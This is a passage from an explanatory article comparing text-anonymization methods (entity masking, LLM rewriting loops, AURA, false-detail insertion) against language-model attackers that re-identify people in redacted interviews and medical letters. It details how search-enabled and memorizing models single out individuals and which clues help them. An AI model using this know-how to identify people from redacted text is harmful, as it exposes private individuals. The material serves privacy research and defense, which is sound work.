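| Recall | 1 identifier | 5 identifiers | 20 identifiers | 80 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 8% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 55% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 88% | almost 100% |

Even a tool with 99% recall would miss at least one identifier in more than half of all documents with 80 identifiers. That number is realistic for long documents, as the European court rulings contain 81 marked mentions on average.

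Krčo and colleagues tested how the number of direct identifiers affects protection by putting one, three or five in easy texts with no indirect identifiers. The worst tool was TEM, which swaps words for similar ones instead of looking for categories of identifier. It failed to protect 33% of people with one identifier and 94% of people with five. If it missed each identifier independently, the figure for five would be 86.5% (1 − 0.67^5), so the real rise was slightly steeper.

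This is probably because the misses aren't independent. The benchmark has only six types of direct identifier. If a tool always missed two of them and never the other four, it would fail on a third of texts with one identifier. But any five of the six types include at least one of those two, so it would fail on 100% of texts with five. TEM's 94% lies between that and the formula's result.

Indirect identifiers can also identify people in combination. When a text contained nine of them and no direct identifiers, attackers singled out 60% of the people Presidio was supposed to protect.

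Counting documents instead of identifiers makes newer tools look worse too. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) concerns police reports in California, where prosecutors are meant to decide on charges without knowing the suspect's race, which a name can reveal. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a recent model for detecting personal information, missed at least one name in 66.6% of cases. Another OpenAI tool, running on the much larger GPT-5.4, did so in 22.8%. If a typical case had ten names (an assumption), the formula would put the two tools' recall at about 90% and 97%, which would look respectable. Developers of a competing tool made the comparison, so they had a reason to look for failures.

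### Thirteen detectors at once

One tool often catches what another misses, so a redactor can run several and mask whatever any of them flags. If two tools each miss 10% of names and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 1%. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, September 2026) combined seven conventional detectors, including Presidio, with six language models. Every flagged passage was replaced with either a pseudonym or a label such as PERSON.

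| Documents | Names caught | Other words wrongly replaced |
|---|---|---|
| German hospital discharge letters | 99.98% | 13% |
| European court rulings | 99.58% | 15% |
| News and other genres, in three languages | 93.52% | 7% |
| Enron emails | 99.06% | 38% |

In the discharge letters, only one of 2,800 mentions of a person stayed in the text. This is the best evidence so far that automated tools can find names reliably. But the union replaces everything that any of the 13 detectors flags, including false alarms. In the emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, it replaced more than a third of the ordinary words, or about 75 words in a 200-word message.

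How much this matters depends on what the text is for. Maier used software to extract medications from the discharge letters before and after redaction. Redacting everything flagged by any of the 15 detectors the study tried lowered the software's score only from 0.371 to 0.346, though 0.371 was already poor. Someone who wants to read the emails, or quote from an interview, would lose much more.

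The near-perfect result for discharge letters also needs some qualification. Another team had already removed the real names from these letters, so Maier inserted invented ones for the system to find. Real names come with more misspellings, nicknames and odd abbreviations. The system also deliberately left all dates in place. Dates made up 85% of the words marked as identifiers, and a date of birth or admission can help identify a patient. At least one identifier other than a date, counting places and organizations, remained in 9.5% of the letters. Detection also still varies by language. In the mixed collection, the 13 detectors caught 99% of names in English, 93% in Chinese and 88% in Arabic.

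Maier then attacked the redacted documents in several ways. One attack tried to match pseudonyms to real names by comparing how often each pseudonym occurs with how common each name is in a public list. It uncovered nobody, and the only names it got right were ones the detectors had missed, which anyone could have read.

A second attack tried to link people across the Enron emails. It compared the words around each mention of a person with the words around 3,697 known people in other messages, and ranked those people by similarity. On the original emails, it ranked the right person first 72% of the time. After redaction, this fell to 0.9%, or 3.9% for a version trained on examples with known answers. Random guessing would succeed 0.03% of the time, so redaction leaves a little information that this kind of attack can use.

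The same attack succeeds less often when redaction tolerates more false alarms. When Maier replaced only the passages that at least two detectors agreed on, the share of names caught in the emails fell from 99% to 83%. The number of names left unredacted rose from 152 to 1,816, and the untrained attack's success rate rose from 0.9% to 5.1%. In a newsletter about the study, Maier concludes that redactors should focus on finding more identifiers rather than on cleverer replacements, which is convincing for these attacks.

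The linkage results for the discharge letters are much less informative, because the attack recovered only 2.7% even before redaction. After redaction it recovered at most 0.7%, which is no better than guessing. Most patients appear in just one letter, and doctors describe everyone in much the same words, so the attack had hardly anything to link.

Only one of the attackers was a language model. Maier gave gpt-oss-120B, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, one marked mention of a person and ten names to choose from. On the original court rulings, it was right 99.5% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 34% with labels and to 11% with pseudonyms, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. On the news collection, it was right 63% of the time with labels and 29% with pseudonyms. On the discharge letters, which aren't public, it did no better than chance with either.

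This pattern suggests that the model had memorized the published texts during training, and that false names, unlike neutral labels, interfered with its recall. Pseudonyms aren't really safer in this case, because an attacker who knows about them can replace each one with a label before querying the model.

None of the attackers used web search. Two of the methods looked at names and nearby words, and the language model was given a shortlist of ten. In the same newsletter, Maier says that with enough detectors, "pseudonymising clinical free text has become very safe". The study supports this for names and for attackers who compare documents with one another, but it doesn't show whether a person or an AI agent could identify a patient by reading a redacted letter and searching the open web for the events in it.

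Lermen and colleagues' agent searched in this way, and removing the direct identifiers didn't stop it. A discharge letter is probably harder for a search agent to match to a person than a Hacker News profile, because hospital stays rarely leave a trace online. Helen's interview is easier to match than the letter. Even if all 13 detectors caught her name, age and town, the interview would still describe the night the clinic flooded, which was probably in the local news.

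## Does rewriting by a language model protect better?

Entity masking leaves the sentence about the flood unchanged, but a language model can rewrite it. In most tests so far, rewriting has protected people better than masking. The size of the improvement depends mainly on whether the model can identify which details to hide.

### The adversarial loop

Most later work builds on the adversarial loop, which uses a language model's skill at guessing personal details to find out what needs hiding. Staab, Vero and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), a year after they had measured how well GPT-4 could profile Reddit users. The user supplies a text and a list of details to hide, such as age and location. Two models, or one model with two sets of instructions, then take turns:

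1. The inference model reads the current text, guesses each detail on the list and explains which clues it used.
2. If it can't infer any of them, the loop stops.
3. Otherwise, the anonymizer reads the guesses and rewrites the passages that gave the details away.
4. The new text goes back to step 1, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The inference model sees only the latest version of the text, as an outsider would.

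Suppose a researcher wants to hide Helen's age, sex and home town but keep her job, and has already deleted her name:

> I'm 46, and I've been a nurse in Alder Falls since my maternity leave ended. I was on shift the night the river flooded the clinic. These days a chatbot drafts my letters to families and I fix the tone.

In the first round, the inference model reports that the writer is 46, lives in Alder Falls and is a woman, because she mentions maternity leave. The anonymizer changes all three passages:

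> I'm in my forties, and I've been a nurse in a small town since I went back to work after having a baby. I was on shift the night the river came into the clinic. These days a chatbot drafts my letters to families and I fix the tone.

In the second round, the inference model still guesses that the writer is a woman, now because of the baby, and that she is between 40 and 49. The anonymizer removes both clues:

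> I've been a nurse in a small town for some years. I was on shift the night the river came into the clinic. These days a chatbot drafts my letters to families and I fix the tone.

The inference model now finds no evidence of the writer's age or sex and can't name the town, so the loop stops. The mention of the river remains after both rounds because a model without web access can't look up which clinic flooded.

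Staab and colleagues tested the loop on 426 real Reddit profiles, using GPT-4 for both roles and as the final attacker. On the original comments, the attacker got 86.7% of the personal details right. Azure, Microsoft's commercial masking service, reduced this to 66.3%, and five rounds of the loop reduced it to 41.6%. When GPT-4 rewrote the comments without seeing the attacker's guesses, five rounds protected privacy less than two rounds with them.

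The attacker was still right 41.6% of the time, but much of what it could infer was vague. After three rounds, it got 46% of countries right but only 1.3% of cities, compared with 24.6% of cities after Azure's masking. Some of the correct guesses also relied on stereotypes, such as that somebody who writes about shades of lipstick is probably a woman. A redactor can't hide that clue without changing what the text is about.

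The rewritten texts were also much easier to read than masked ones. In a study with 50 participants, people considered 93% of the rewritten texts usable in place of the original, but only 37% of those masked by Azure. Participants' ratings of how well the text kept its meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.79 after one round of rewriting to 0.67 after three. Each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment.

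### What happens when the list is incomplete

Staab and colleagues set the loop to hide the same eight attributes that the attacker would later guess. Outside a test, nobody knows in advance which details an attacker will use. Krčo and colleagues therefore ran the loop with four different lists of attributes to hide. They used RAT-Bench, their benchmark of synthetic texts about people with rare combinations of details. GPT-4.1 played both roles in the loop and then attacked the rewritten texts. The table shows the share of people it could still single out.

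| List given to the loop | Easy | Hard | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 types of detail in the benchmark | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| The same 15 and ten others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Five of the 15, chosen at random | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Presidio's standard categories | 56% | 84% | 26% |
| No redaction | 100% | 98% | 32% |

With the right list, the loop beat every other tool in the benchmark on both easy and hard texts. Adding ten unnecessary entries to the list did little harm. Each figure comes from 100 texts, so the small differences between the top two rows could be chance.

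The loop did much worse with an incomplete list. With five of the 15 types, it left 44% of people identifiable on easy texts, whereas GPT-4.1 with one short prompt and no loop left 26%. With Presidio's categories, the loop left 56%, compared with 41% for Presidio itself. The list seems to narrow what the model removes. A model given a general instruction to remove personal information has to determine what counts, while a model in the loop acts on guesses about the listed details and may leave everything else alone.

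However, the model also seems to remove some details it wasn't told to look for. Each easy text contains one of six types of direct identifier, and a random choice of five types out of 15 would on average omit that identifier in two thirds of texts. If the loop hid only the types on its list, the attacker should have succeeded at least that often, but its success rate was 44%. An unusually lucky choice of five types could also explain the lower rate.

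A longer list can solve this problem in a benchmark, where the types of detail are known. It wouldn't help Helen much, because few people would think to add "floods at work" to the list.

### Using a search agent to write the list

Li and colleagues, who had matched 53 of the Anthropic interviews to public records, built a three-stage system called AURA that makes a separate list for each text.

First, a search agent attacks the original transcript and reports which clues led it to a candidate. Another model turns these clues into broad categories, such as research area, software used or career stage, and adds them to the eight attributes from the original loop. The agent runs only once per transcript because running it in every round of rewriting would cost too much.

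AURA then runs the adversarial loop with the longer list for up to five rounds, but uses the rewritten text only to find the risky passages. It compares this text with the original and masks every passage the loop changed.

Finally, a model produces four versions of the transcript, filling in the masks and leaving the rest unchanged. Other models check each version for details an attacker could still infer, descriptions that are too specific, and lost research value. The choice between versions depends first on privacy, and research value only breaks ties.

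In Helen's case, the search agent would probably find news reports about the flooded clinic. AURA could then mask the end of that sentence:

> I was on shift [MASK].

It might fill the gap like this:

> I was on shift during an emergency at the clinic.

The standard list includes occupation, so AURA would probably also replace "nurse" with something vaguer.

Li and colleagues tested AURA and several other redactors on the 53 interviews. Three models with web search then tried to identify the interviewees. In the table, the adversarial loop and AURA both use GPT-4.1, except in the last row, where AURA uses Qwen3.5-35B, a free model from Alibaba.

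| Redactor | Identified by GPT-5.1 | By GPT-5.4-mini | By Gemini 3 Flash | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One detailed prompt | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One minimal prompt | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Adversarial loop | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight standard attributes | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, adaptive list | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| AURA, adaptive list, Qwen | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |

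The three attackers identified 0 to 7 of the 53 people across all versions of AURA with an adaptive list, 10 to 12 with the earlier loop, and 26 to 40 with Presidio. With so few transcripts, a difference like that between 7 and 12 could be due to chance, but the adaptive list did better against all three attackers.

The list seems to account for most of this improvement. When AURA had only the eight standard attributes, the attackers identified 10.7 people on average, nearly the same as the loop's 11. Masking and rebuilding did help preserve content. With the same list and the same model, AURA kept 72.7% of the content and the loop 66.3%, because the loop often rewrote whole sentences where AURA replaced a few words.

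AURA had an advantage in this test because its list came from attacking the same transcripts with the same attack prompt. This is a legitimate part of the method, since a real redactor can also attack a text before publishing it, but it means the attackers in the test were much like the one used to produce AURA's list. The Qwen results are more convincing in this respect because a DeepSeek model wrote the lists and none of the three attackers contributed to them.

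### What counts as useful content

The last column makes the losses look larger than they would be for many studies, because it counts pairs of facts. From each interview, Li and colleagues extracted facts about the person's background, such as "health services researcher", and facts about how the person uses AI. They then paired every background fact with every AI fact from the same interview. A pair counts as kept only if a model can still recover both facts from the redacted text. An interview that keeps 80% of its background facts and 95% of its AI facts therefore scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%.

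Almost all of the loss was in the background facts. Every redactor in the table kept at least 95% of the facts about AI use, but the loop kept only 67% of the background facts, and AURA with an adaptive list and GPT-4.1 kept 70%. Someone who only wants to know what people do with chatbots would therefore lose very little by using AURA, but a comparison of nurses with teachers would lose more. Some of that loss is probably unavoidable, because the facts that distinguish the two groups also help to identify their members.

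### Why the longer prompt leaked more

Many people would redact an interview by pasting it into a chatbot with a short request. Li and colleagues tested this approach with a minimal prompt and a detailed one. The minimal prompt told the model to remove sensitive information so that nobody could re-identify the interviewee, while keeping the insight. The detailed prompt listed what to generalize, including names, organizations, tools and revealing combinations of role, timeline and achievements. Against every attacker, the detailed prompt left about twice as many people identifiable as the minimal one.

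The likely reason is that most of the additional instructions were about what to keep. They told the model to rewrite only the parts that could reveal the person's identity and to make minimal, local edits. The model had to judge which parts were revealing without attacking the text or searching the web, and when it was unsure, these instructions favoured leaving a passage alone. The result was close to Presidio's in both privacy and content. Li and colleagues similarly attribute the difference to the tension between privacy and utility within a single pass, but they didn't test the instructions one at a time, so it's unclear which of them caused the difference.

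The minimal prompt gave the model more freedom, which also left more room for mistakes. Human judges compared 16 passages from each method with the originals and found false information in eight written with the minimal prompt and five written with the detailed one. Some of the minimal prompt's better protection may therefore be accidental, since an attacker who searches for a wrong detail is less likely to find the right person.

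### Replacing true details with false ones

Some redactors insert false details on purpose. *IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant of the loop in which the user picks a false value for each attribute, or the software does so at random. The anonymizer then adds hints that point to the false value. To make Helen seem 25, for example, it might write that she became a nurse last year, straight after college. The loop stops when its own inference model predicts the wrong value.

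On 525 synthetic conversations, this reduced the attacker's accuracy from 71.2% to 7.2%. The ordinary loop, running on the same small model, reduced it only to 43.2%. More than 80% of the texts needed just one round. The 7.2% is probably too favourable, because Microsoft's Phi-3-small was both the rewriter and the attacker, and the loop stops when that model's attack fails. With three other models as the rewriter, the attacker's accuracy was between 13.5% and 15.4%, still far below the ordinary loop's 43.2%.

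IncogniText scored 92.2% on utility, compared with 98.8% for the ordinary loop. The model that judged utility counted the false hints as hallucinations. Frikha and colleagues reply that the writer wants these changes and needs them to fool the attacker.

In *Sanitization or Deception?*, Paudel, Mandal and colleagues object that fooling the attacker isn't the same as protecting privacy. In one of their examples, a man wants to hide his sex, and the software replaces a male emoji with a female one. The attacker then confidently but wrongly guesses that the writer is a woman. They argue that a redactor should reduce both the attacker's accuracy and its confidence, and that confident wrong guesses can also do harm, for instance if an employer or advertiser acts on them.

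They measure accuracy and confidence against p, the chance that the attacker's best guess would be right if it knew only the topic of the conversation. For a single topic, their two formulas simplify to

leakage = log₂(accuracy / p)

confidence boost = log₂(average confidence / p)

Both are measured in bits, so a value of 1 means twice the starting level and −1 means half. They then average over topics. Suppose the attacker is guessing a writer's sex and the topic gives nothing away, so that p is 50%. The accuracy and confidence figures here are invented:

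| Text | Accuracy | Confidence | Leakage | Confidence boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Clue removed | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| False clue added | 10% | 90% | −2.3 | 0.85 |

Adding a false clue gives the best protection when measured only by the attacker's accuracy, but the confidence column shows that the attacker is still confident in its guesses.

Paudel and colleagues had three models rewrite synthetic Reddit conversations, first to hide a detail and then to mislead. All three reduced the attacking model's accuracy and confidence when told to hide the detail. They reduced its accuracy further when told to mislead, but it mostly stayed as confident as before when the rewriter was GPT-4.1 or Llama 3.3, a free model from Meta. Models therefore seem able to hide a detail without replacing it with a lie if the instructions are clear. However, the attacking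 model reported its own confidence, and those reports may not be reliable.

Whether a false detail matters depends on who reads the text. On a forum, it does little harm if a pseudonymous user appears to live in the wrong city. But a researcher comparing younger and older nurses would get wrong results from an interview that falsely gives Helen's age as 25, and might never find out. A false detail could also lead a search agent to a real person who fits it.

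Another technical objection is that an attacker can guess wrong even though the revealing clue is still in the text. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, trained a small model to anonymize text by rewarding it for good rewrites. When they penalized only correct guesses by the attacker used in training, the model learned to keep the clue and reword it just enough to make that attacker guess wrong. A stronger attacker still guessed correctly. They fixed this by penalizing any confident guess, right or wrong, which forced the model to delete the clue. IncogniText may have the same weakness, because its loop stops at the first wrong guess.

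Redactors can also make text vaguer without making it false. The instructions Li and colleagues used for the loop allow "my husband" to become "my partner" but not "my wife". *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026) describes INTACT, a tool that applies the same principle to entity masking by replacing each passage a detector flags with a true but less specific description.

Models don't always follow such instructions. Judges found false information in 13% of 122 passages rewritten by AURA and in three of 16 rewritten by the loop, although both were instructed not to invent anything. One rewrite turned a student nearing the end of a doctorate into someone who had recently finished a research project, and another turned a supervisor into a colleague. Neither change affects what the interviewee said about AI, but the first could cause a study of how students use AI to leave out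 that interviewee.

### Rewriting without sending the text away

The strongest models run on their developers' computers, so anyone who uses one to anonymize a medical note has to send the original note to another company. Many hospitals can't accept that, so they need a model they can run themselves.

Smaller models are generally worse at this job. When Staab and colleagues ran the loop on five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model, each size balanced privacy and utility better than the next smaller one. The best free model they tested, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), nearly matched GPT-4, but it needs far more memory than an ordinary laptop has.

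Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, ran the loop with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which needs only about 4 gigabytes of graphics memory when compressed. Its rewrites cut the success rate of the attacker, the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, from 44.4% to 19.5%. But a judge gave them only 3.5 out of 10 for preserving the meaning, because lively personal stories had turned into bland summaries.

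The main cause was false alarms. A small model in the attacker's role often reports clues that aren't there or hardly matter, and the anonymizer deletes harmless passages in response. This happens in every round, so the text keeps getting worse after the real clues are gone.

Duan and colleagues added a third role, an arbitrator, which checks each reported clue before the anonymizer acts on it. It rates each clue as high, medium, low or invalid, and the loop stops once no valid clues remain. The same small model can do this because checking a specific claim is easier than coming up with one. The score for preserving meaning doubled to 7.1, while the attacker's success rate rose only slightly, to 21.3%. On a second set of texts, in which real Reddit users disclosed health conditions, the arbitrator improved privacy and preserved more of the meaning. It also helped when the much larger DeepSeek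 model did the rewriting, so large models over-edit too.

Human annotators checked 200 of the arbitrator's decisions and found that, with Llama, it let through 95% of the real clues, but 42% of everything it let through was a false alarm. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed 14% of the real clues. False alarms are the better kind of error for a redactor, because they lead it to remove a few words unnecessarily, while a missed clue could identify someone.

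Duan and colleagues also tested IncogniText with the same small Llama model. The attacker succeeded 12.3% of the time, less often than against the loop with an arbitrator, but only 35% of IncogniText's rewrites were free of invented information.

Training can also make a small model better at anonymizing. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on rewrites by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They then trained it further on its own rewrites, rewarding those that hid details and preserved meaning. They had to block several shortcuts besides the disguised clues. For instance, without a minimum length, the model produced almost empty texts, which leak nothing. The finished model costs about 1% as much to run as GPT-4o. It removed substantially more private information than the loop did with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5, two inexpensive commercial models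 from 2025, and its overall balance between privacy and utility was comparable or better.

Paudel and colleagues found a way to run the loop on any model with a single prompt, which tells the model to rewrite the text, attack its own version and keep revising before it answers. This took about a fifth as much text processing as the full loop, with no significant difference in privacy or utility. However, they told the model which detail to hide, so the result is weak evidence of how well the prompt works on texts where nobody knows which details are revealing.

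For such texts, AURA's adaptive list has given the best results among these rewriting methods, but it is the hardest part to keep private. The free Qwen models did the rewriting as well as GPT-4.1, and a hospital with good hardware could run them itself. However, a search agent first needs the original transcript. Even if the hospital runs the agent too, the agent sends its searches to an outside search engine, and a search for a nurse at a flooded clinic contains much of what the redactor is trying to hide.

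## What happens when the attacker is a stronger model?

In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.1 identified 26 of the 53 people after Presidio masked the text, but GPT-5.4-mini identified 40. Both models read the same text, so a redactor's score depends partly on the attacker. Anyone who publishes a redacted text should expect better attackers than those tested, and needs to know how much protection the text loses as attackers improve.

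AgentDoxx, which Wen and Li published in October 2026, gives the most direct evidence. They ran nine models in fifteen configurations, varying whether the model could search the web and how much it reasoned. They knew every interviewee's real name.

### Interviews with known answers

The people in AgentDoxx come from r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users explain who they are and invite questions. Wen and Li kept 822 people whose posts linked to at least one usable web page. A language model used these pages to list facts about each person, and GPT-5.4-mini then wrote an interview in which that person discusses using AI at work. All the interviews share eight core questions based on ten of the Anthropic interviews.

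GPT-5.4-mini had to hint at direct identifiers instead of stating them, so a named employer might become "the hospital I work at". Two other OpenAI models checked for remaining identifiers, wrong occupations and contradictions with the list of facts, and people reviewed everything either model flagged. The reviewers removed a company's name if the speaker had founded it, but could keep it if the speaker only worked there. They also removed all personal names, including those of colleagues and co-authors.

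To check whether the interviews were realistic, the researchers showed 30 people a mix of 50 synthetic and 50 real ones. The participants were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing, and judged about 70% of each kind to be real.

The interviews mention or hint at about half of the facts on each person's list. Almost half of those facts come up in the first answer, where people describe their work, so a redactor with little time should probably start there.

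These people are unusually easy to look up. More than half are journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors or actors, and Wen and Li warn against treating their results as the risk to the general population. Counting only confident answers, the attackers identified 51% of the professors on average but only 6% of the actors. A professor's university, research topic and publications together usually fit just one person, while an actor shares each film with a large cast.

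### Search and memory

Attackers with web access could run up to ten searches per interview. Wen and Li removed all search results from r/IAmA because they could have revealed the answer. The five best configurations each named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the 822 people. Two of the five used open-weight models from Chinese companies, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run.

The attackers could suggest several candidates per interview, and most of the names were wrong. However, their confidence ratings were usually a good guide to which answers were correct. For the six strongest configurations with search, keeping only answers rated high or very high confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%.

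Wen and Li also ran four of the models without search. Three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) still named 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training. GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, named only 2.8%.

Models also use their memory even when they can search. If a model searches for someone's name before it has appeared in any results, the name can't have come from those results. The researchers used the order of events to tell which names the model remembered and which it found by searching, then attacked both groups of interviews again without search.

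| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| People named from memory, then looked up | 22.4% | 20.9% |
| People whose names first appeared in search results | 19.1% | 20.8% |
| Share of the remembered group still named without search | 81% | 80% |
| Share of the found group still named without search | 25% | 18% |

The two models identified about as many people from memory as with search. The Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model from July 2026, relied much more on search. Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, and both Gemini models identified three to five times as many people with search as from memory.

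Search also helps a model confirm its guesses. Without it, Kimi K3 gave confident answers for only 12.3% of interviews, down from 39.4%, though more than 93% of those answers were still right. DeepSeek became overconfident, and the precision of its most confident answers fell from 99% to 55%. Its memory is therefore much less useful to an attacker who can't check the names.

The redactor's best chance against an attacker that uses search is to stop it from finding a page about the person. Once the right name appeared in any search result, the attackers identified the person 91.2% of the time, but even the best configuration found a page with the right name for only 53.3% of the interviews. Removing a detail that leads to such a page therefore protects the person more than removing one that only helps to confirm a match.

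A redactor has to test what models remember by asking several of them, with search turned off, whom the text is about, because a web search can't reveal this. The check can stay private if the redactor runs an open-weight model on its own computers. But if the model recognizes the person, taking down the web page won't help, since the model has already learned from it. Wen and Li estimate that blocking search alone would leave roughly half of Kimi K3's and GLM-5.3 Flash's successful identifications intact.

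Memorized training data probably matters less for Helen than for the people in AgentDoxx, who had all written about themselves in public. The models may have been trained on those people's r/IAmA posts, which the researchers could remove from the search results but not from the models. The 15% to 28% range may therefore be too high even for other people with a similar public profile.

### How well each defence worked

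Wen and Li tested several ways of editing 143 of the interviews, using twelve of the fifteen configurations as attackers. They masked entities with Presidio, which changed only 0.42% of the characters because the names were already gone. The test therefore measures what masking adds after a first round of redaction. In a second version, a model also paraphrased the masked text.

In another defence, a model trained using earlier attacks chose which passages to change. GPT-5.4-mini first read interviews alongside the facts about each person, the attackers' searches and their results, and marked the passages that gave the person away. The researchers used these markings to train a much smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to pick out risky passages in interviews it hadn't seen. They tried both redacting and paraphrasing these passages.

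For the last defence, a model replaced every listed fact it could find in the interview with a plausible false one of the same type. The table shows how many people the attackers still named, on average and for three individual models. Llama 4 Maverick is an open-weight model from Meta.

| Defence | Mean of 12 attackers | GPT-4.1 Mini with search | Llama 4 Maverick | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
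| None | 75.1% | 42.0% | 42.7% | 97.2% |
| Entity masking | 62.0% | 26.6% | 35.0% | 85.3% |
| Learned passages, paraphrased | 48.4% | 16.8% | 16.8% | 71.3% |
| Masking and paraphrase | 45.9% | 18.9% | 18.2% | 65.0% |
| Learned passages, redacted | 35.1% | 11.2% | 10.5% | 54.5% |
| False details | 34.2% | 15.4% | 14.7% | 56.6% |

Entity masking did least. Paraphrasing the masked text helped more, but it left the main facts of a person's life in place.

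Redacting the passages the small model marked after training worked almost as well as inserting false details, and it didn't make the interviews untrue. Training reduced the share of text the model marked from 8.22% to 2.66% and raised the share of its markings that overlapped with GPT-5.4-mini's from 20% to 77%. However, the trained model found only 52% of the text that GPT-5.4-mini had marked, which may explain why so many people were still identifiable.

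This method is promising for organizations that need to keep texts on their own computers, since the trained model is small enough to run locally. But the training examples came from attacks by the same models that later tested the defence. Wen and Li say the method still needs testing against other attackers and on other groups of people. They also didn't measure how useful the edited interviews remained.

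The paper reports that at least one attacker still named 85.3% of the people after masking. Kimi K3 alone also scored 85.3%, so the other eleven attackers would have to have named nobody that Kimi K3 missed. That would be surprising, because with false details at least one attacker named 99 of the 143 people, while Kimi K3 alone named only 81. The 85.3% may therefore be too low.

Instructing the attacking models not to identify anyone cut mean accuracy to 21.6%, but an attacker can leave that instruction out.

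### Comparing weak and strong attackers

GPT-4.1 Mini named 60 of the 143 people before masking and 38 afterwards, a fall of 37%. Kimi K3 went from 139 to 122, a fall of only 12%. The same calculation for all the defences gives these reductions:

| Defence | GPT-4.1 Mini with search | Llama 4 Maverick | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity masking | 37% | 18% | 12% |
| Learned passages, paraphrased | 60% | 61% | 27% |
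| Masking and paraphrase | 55% | 57% | 33% |
| Learned passages, redacted | 73% | 75% | 44% |
| False details | 63% | 66% | 42% |

Every defence removed a smaller share of Kimi K3's successes than of GPT-4.1 Mini's. For masking, though, much of the difference depends on which weak attacker is used for comparison. Llama 4 Maverick initially succeeded at almost the same rate as GPT-4.1 Mini, but masking removed only 18% of its successes, about the same share as for some of the strongest attackers. The other four defences reduced both weak models' success by similar amounts, so there is better evidence that those defences work less well against a strong attacker.

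In absolute numbers, redacting the learned passages stopped more identifications by Kimi K3 (61) than by GPT-4.1 Mini (44). But Kimi K3 had identified many more people to begin with, and it still named 78 after redaction, compared with 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. A redactor tested only against GPT-4.1 Mini would look about five times as safe as it is against Kimi K3.

A likely reason is that strong models need fewer details. If Kimi K3 can find someone from any two of five details, it can still find them after two are deleted, while a weaker model that needs four would fail.

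Wen and Li chose the 143 interviews only from those that at least one of the twelve attackers had already solved, so the 85.3% is not the share of all 822 people who remain identifiable after masking. The sample also seems to favour easy cases. Kimi K3 named 97.2% of the people in the sample, but about 77% of the 506 people whom at least one configuration had named, or about 48% of all 822.

The sample also leaves out the 316 people whom no configuration had named. A stronger model might identify some of them even after redaction, and its advantage would be clearest in this group. The test can show how many identifications by current attackers a defence prevents, but it can't count the additional people a stronger model would identify.

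Luck may also make the defences look slightly better than they are, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. When Li and colleagues repeated attacks on 17 redacted interviews on the same day, the result changed for zero to two interviews, depending on the attacker. The results without any defence seem to come from the original attacks, which were used to choose the sample. If so, some of those successes were lucky, and repeating the attacks on the unedited interviews would also have produced a lower score. This matters most for masking, which had the smallest effect.

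### Why false details didn't fool every model

Replacing facts with false ones more than halved the attackers' mean accuracy while changing only 0.85% of the characters. But several models that reasoned before answering detected contradictions in the interviews, treated them as transcription errors, and kept the candidate who fitted the remaining details.

Suppose a redactor changes Helen's town to Stonebridge and her age to 31, but overlooks the sentence about the river flooding her clinic. No nurse fits the whole interview any more. A search for the flooded clinic leads to Alder Falls, where Helen fits everything except the town and the age. A 31-year-old nurse in Stonebridge matches the town and age but has never worked in a flooded clinic. If the flood is the more distinctive clue, Helen remains the best candidate, and a transcription error could reasonably explain the mismatches. Narayanan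 and Shmatikov's Netflix attack tolerated wrong ratings for much the same reason.

To prevent this, the redactor has to change every passage that supports the original fact. In Helen's interview, that means changing details of the flood as well as the town, and perhaps replacing the flood with a different emergency. The interview would then be harder to trace to her, but more of it would be false.

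The size of the improvement in AgentDoxx also depends on information that an ordinary redactor wouldn't have. The model that inserted the false details had the list of facts used to write the interview, so it could look for those facts.

Across the search experiments, when the right name appeared in the results but the model didn't choose it, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time. Wen and Li point out that a defence that works by misdirecting the attacker, as false details can, moves the harm to somebody else.

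### Different models are good at different things

The gap between attackers depends partly on how the redactor changed the text. After masking, DeepSeek-V4 Flash named 120 of the 143 people and Kimi K3 named 122, so a test that used only masking would have made them look about equally dangerous. When the redactor used false details instead, DeepSeek named only 51 and Kimi K3 named 81.

Li and colleagues found something similar when they tested AURA and other redactors. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, but it identified more people than GPT-5.1 under 14 of the 18 redaction settings. It identified 14 more people after Presidio's masking but only one more after the adversarial loop. GPT-5.1 identified more only at three settings of a method that scrambles the text word by word, and the two tied at another.

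The choice of attacker can also change which redactor looks best. Against GPT-5.1, AURA with the eight standard attributes and the larger Qwen model left three people identifiable, while the adversarial loop left 11. Against GPT-5.4-mini, each left 12.

### What reasoning adds

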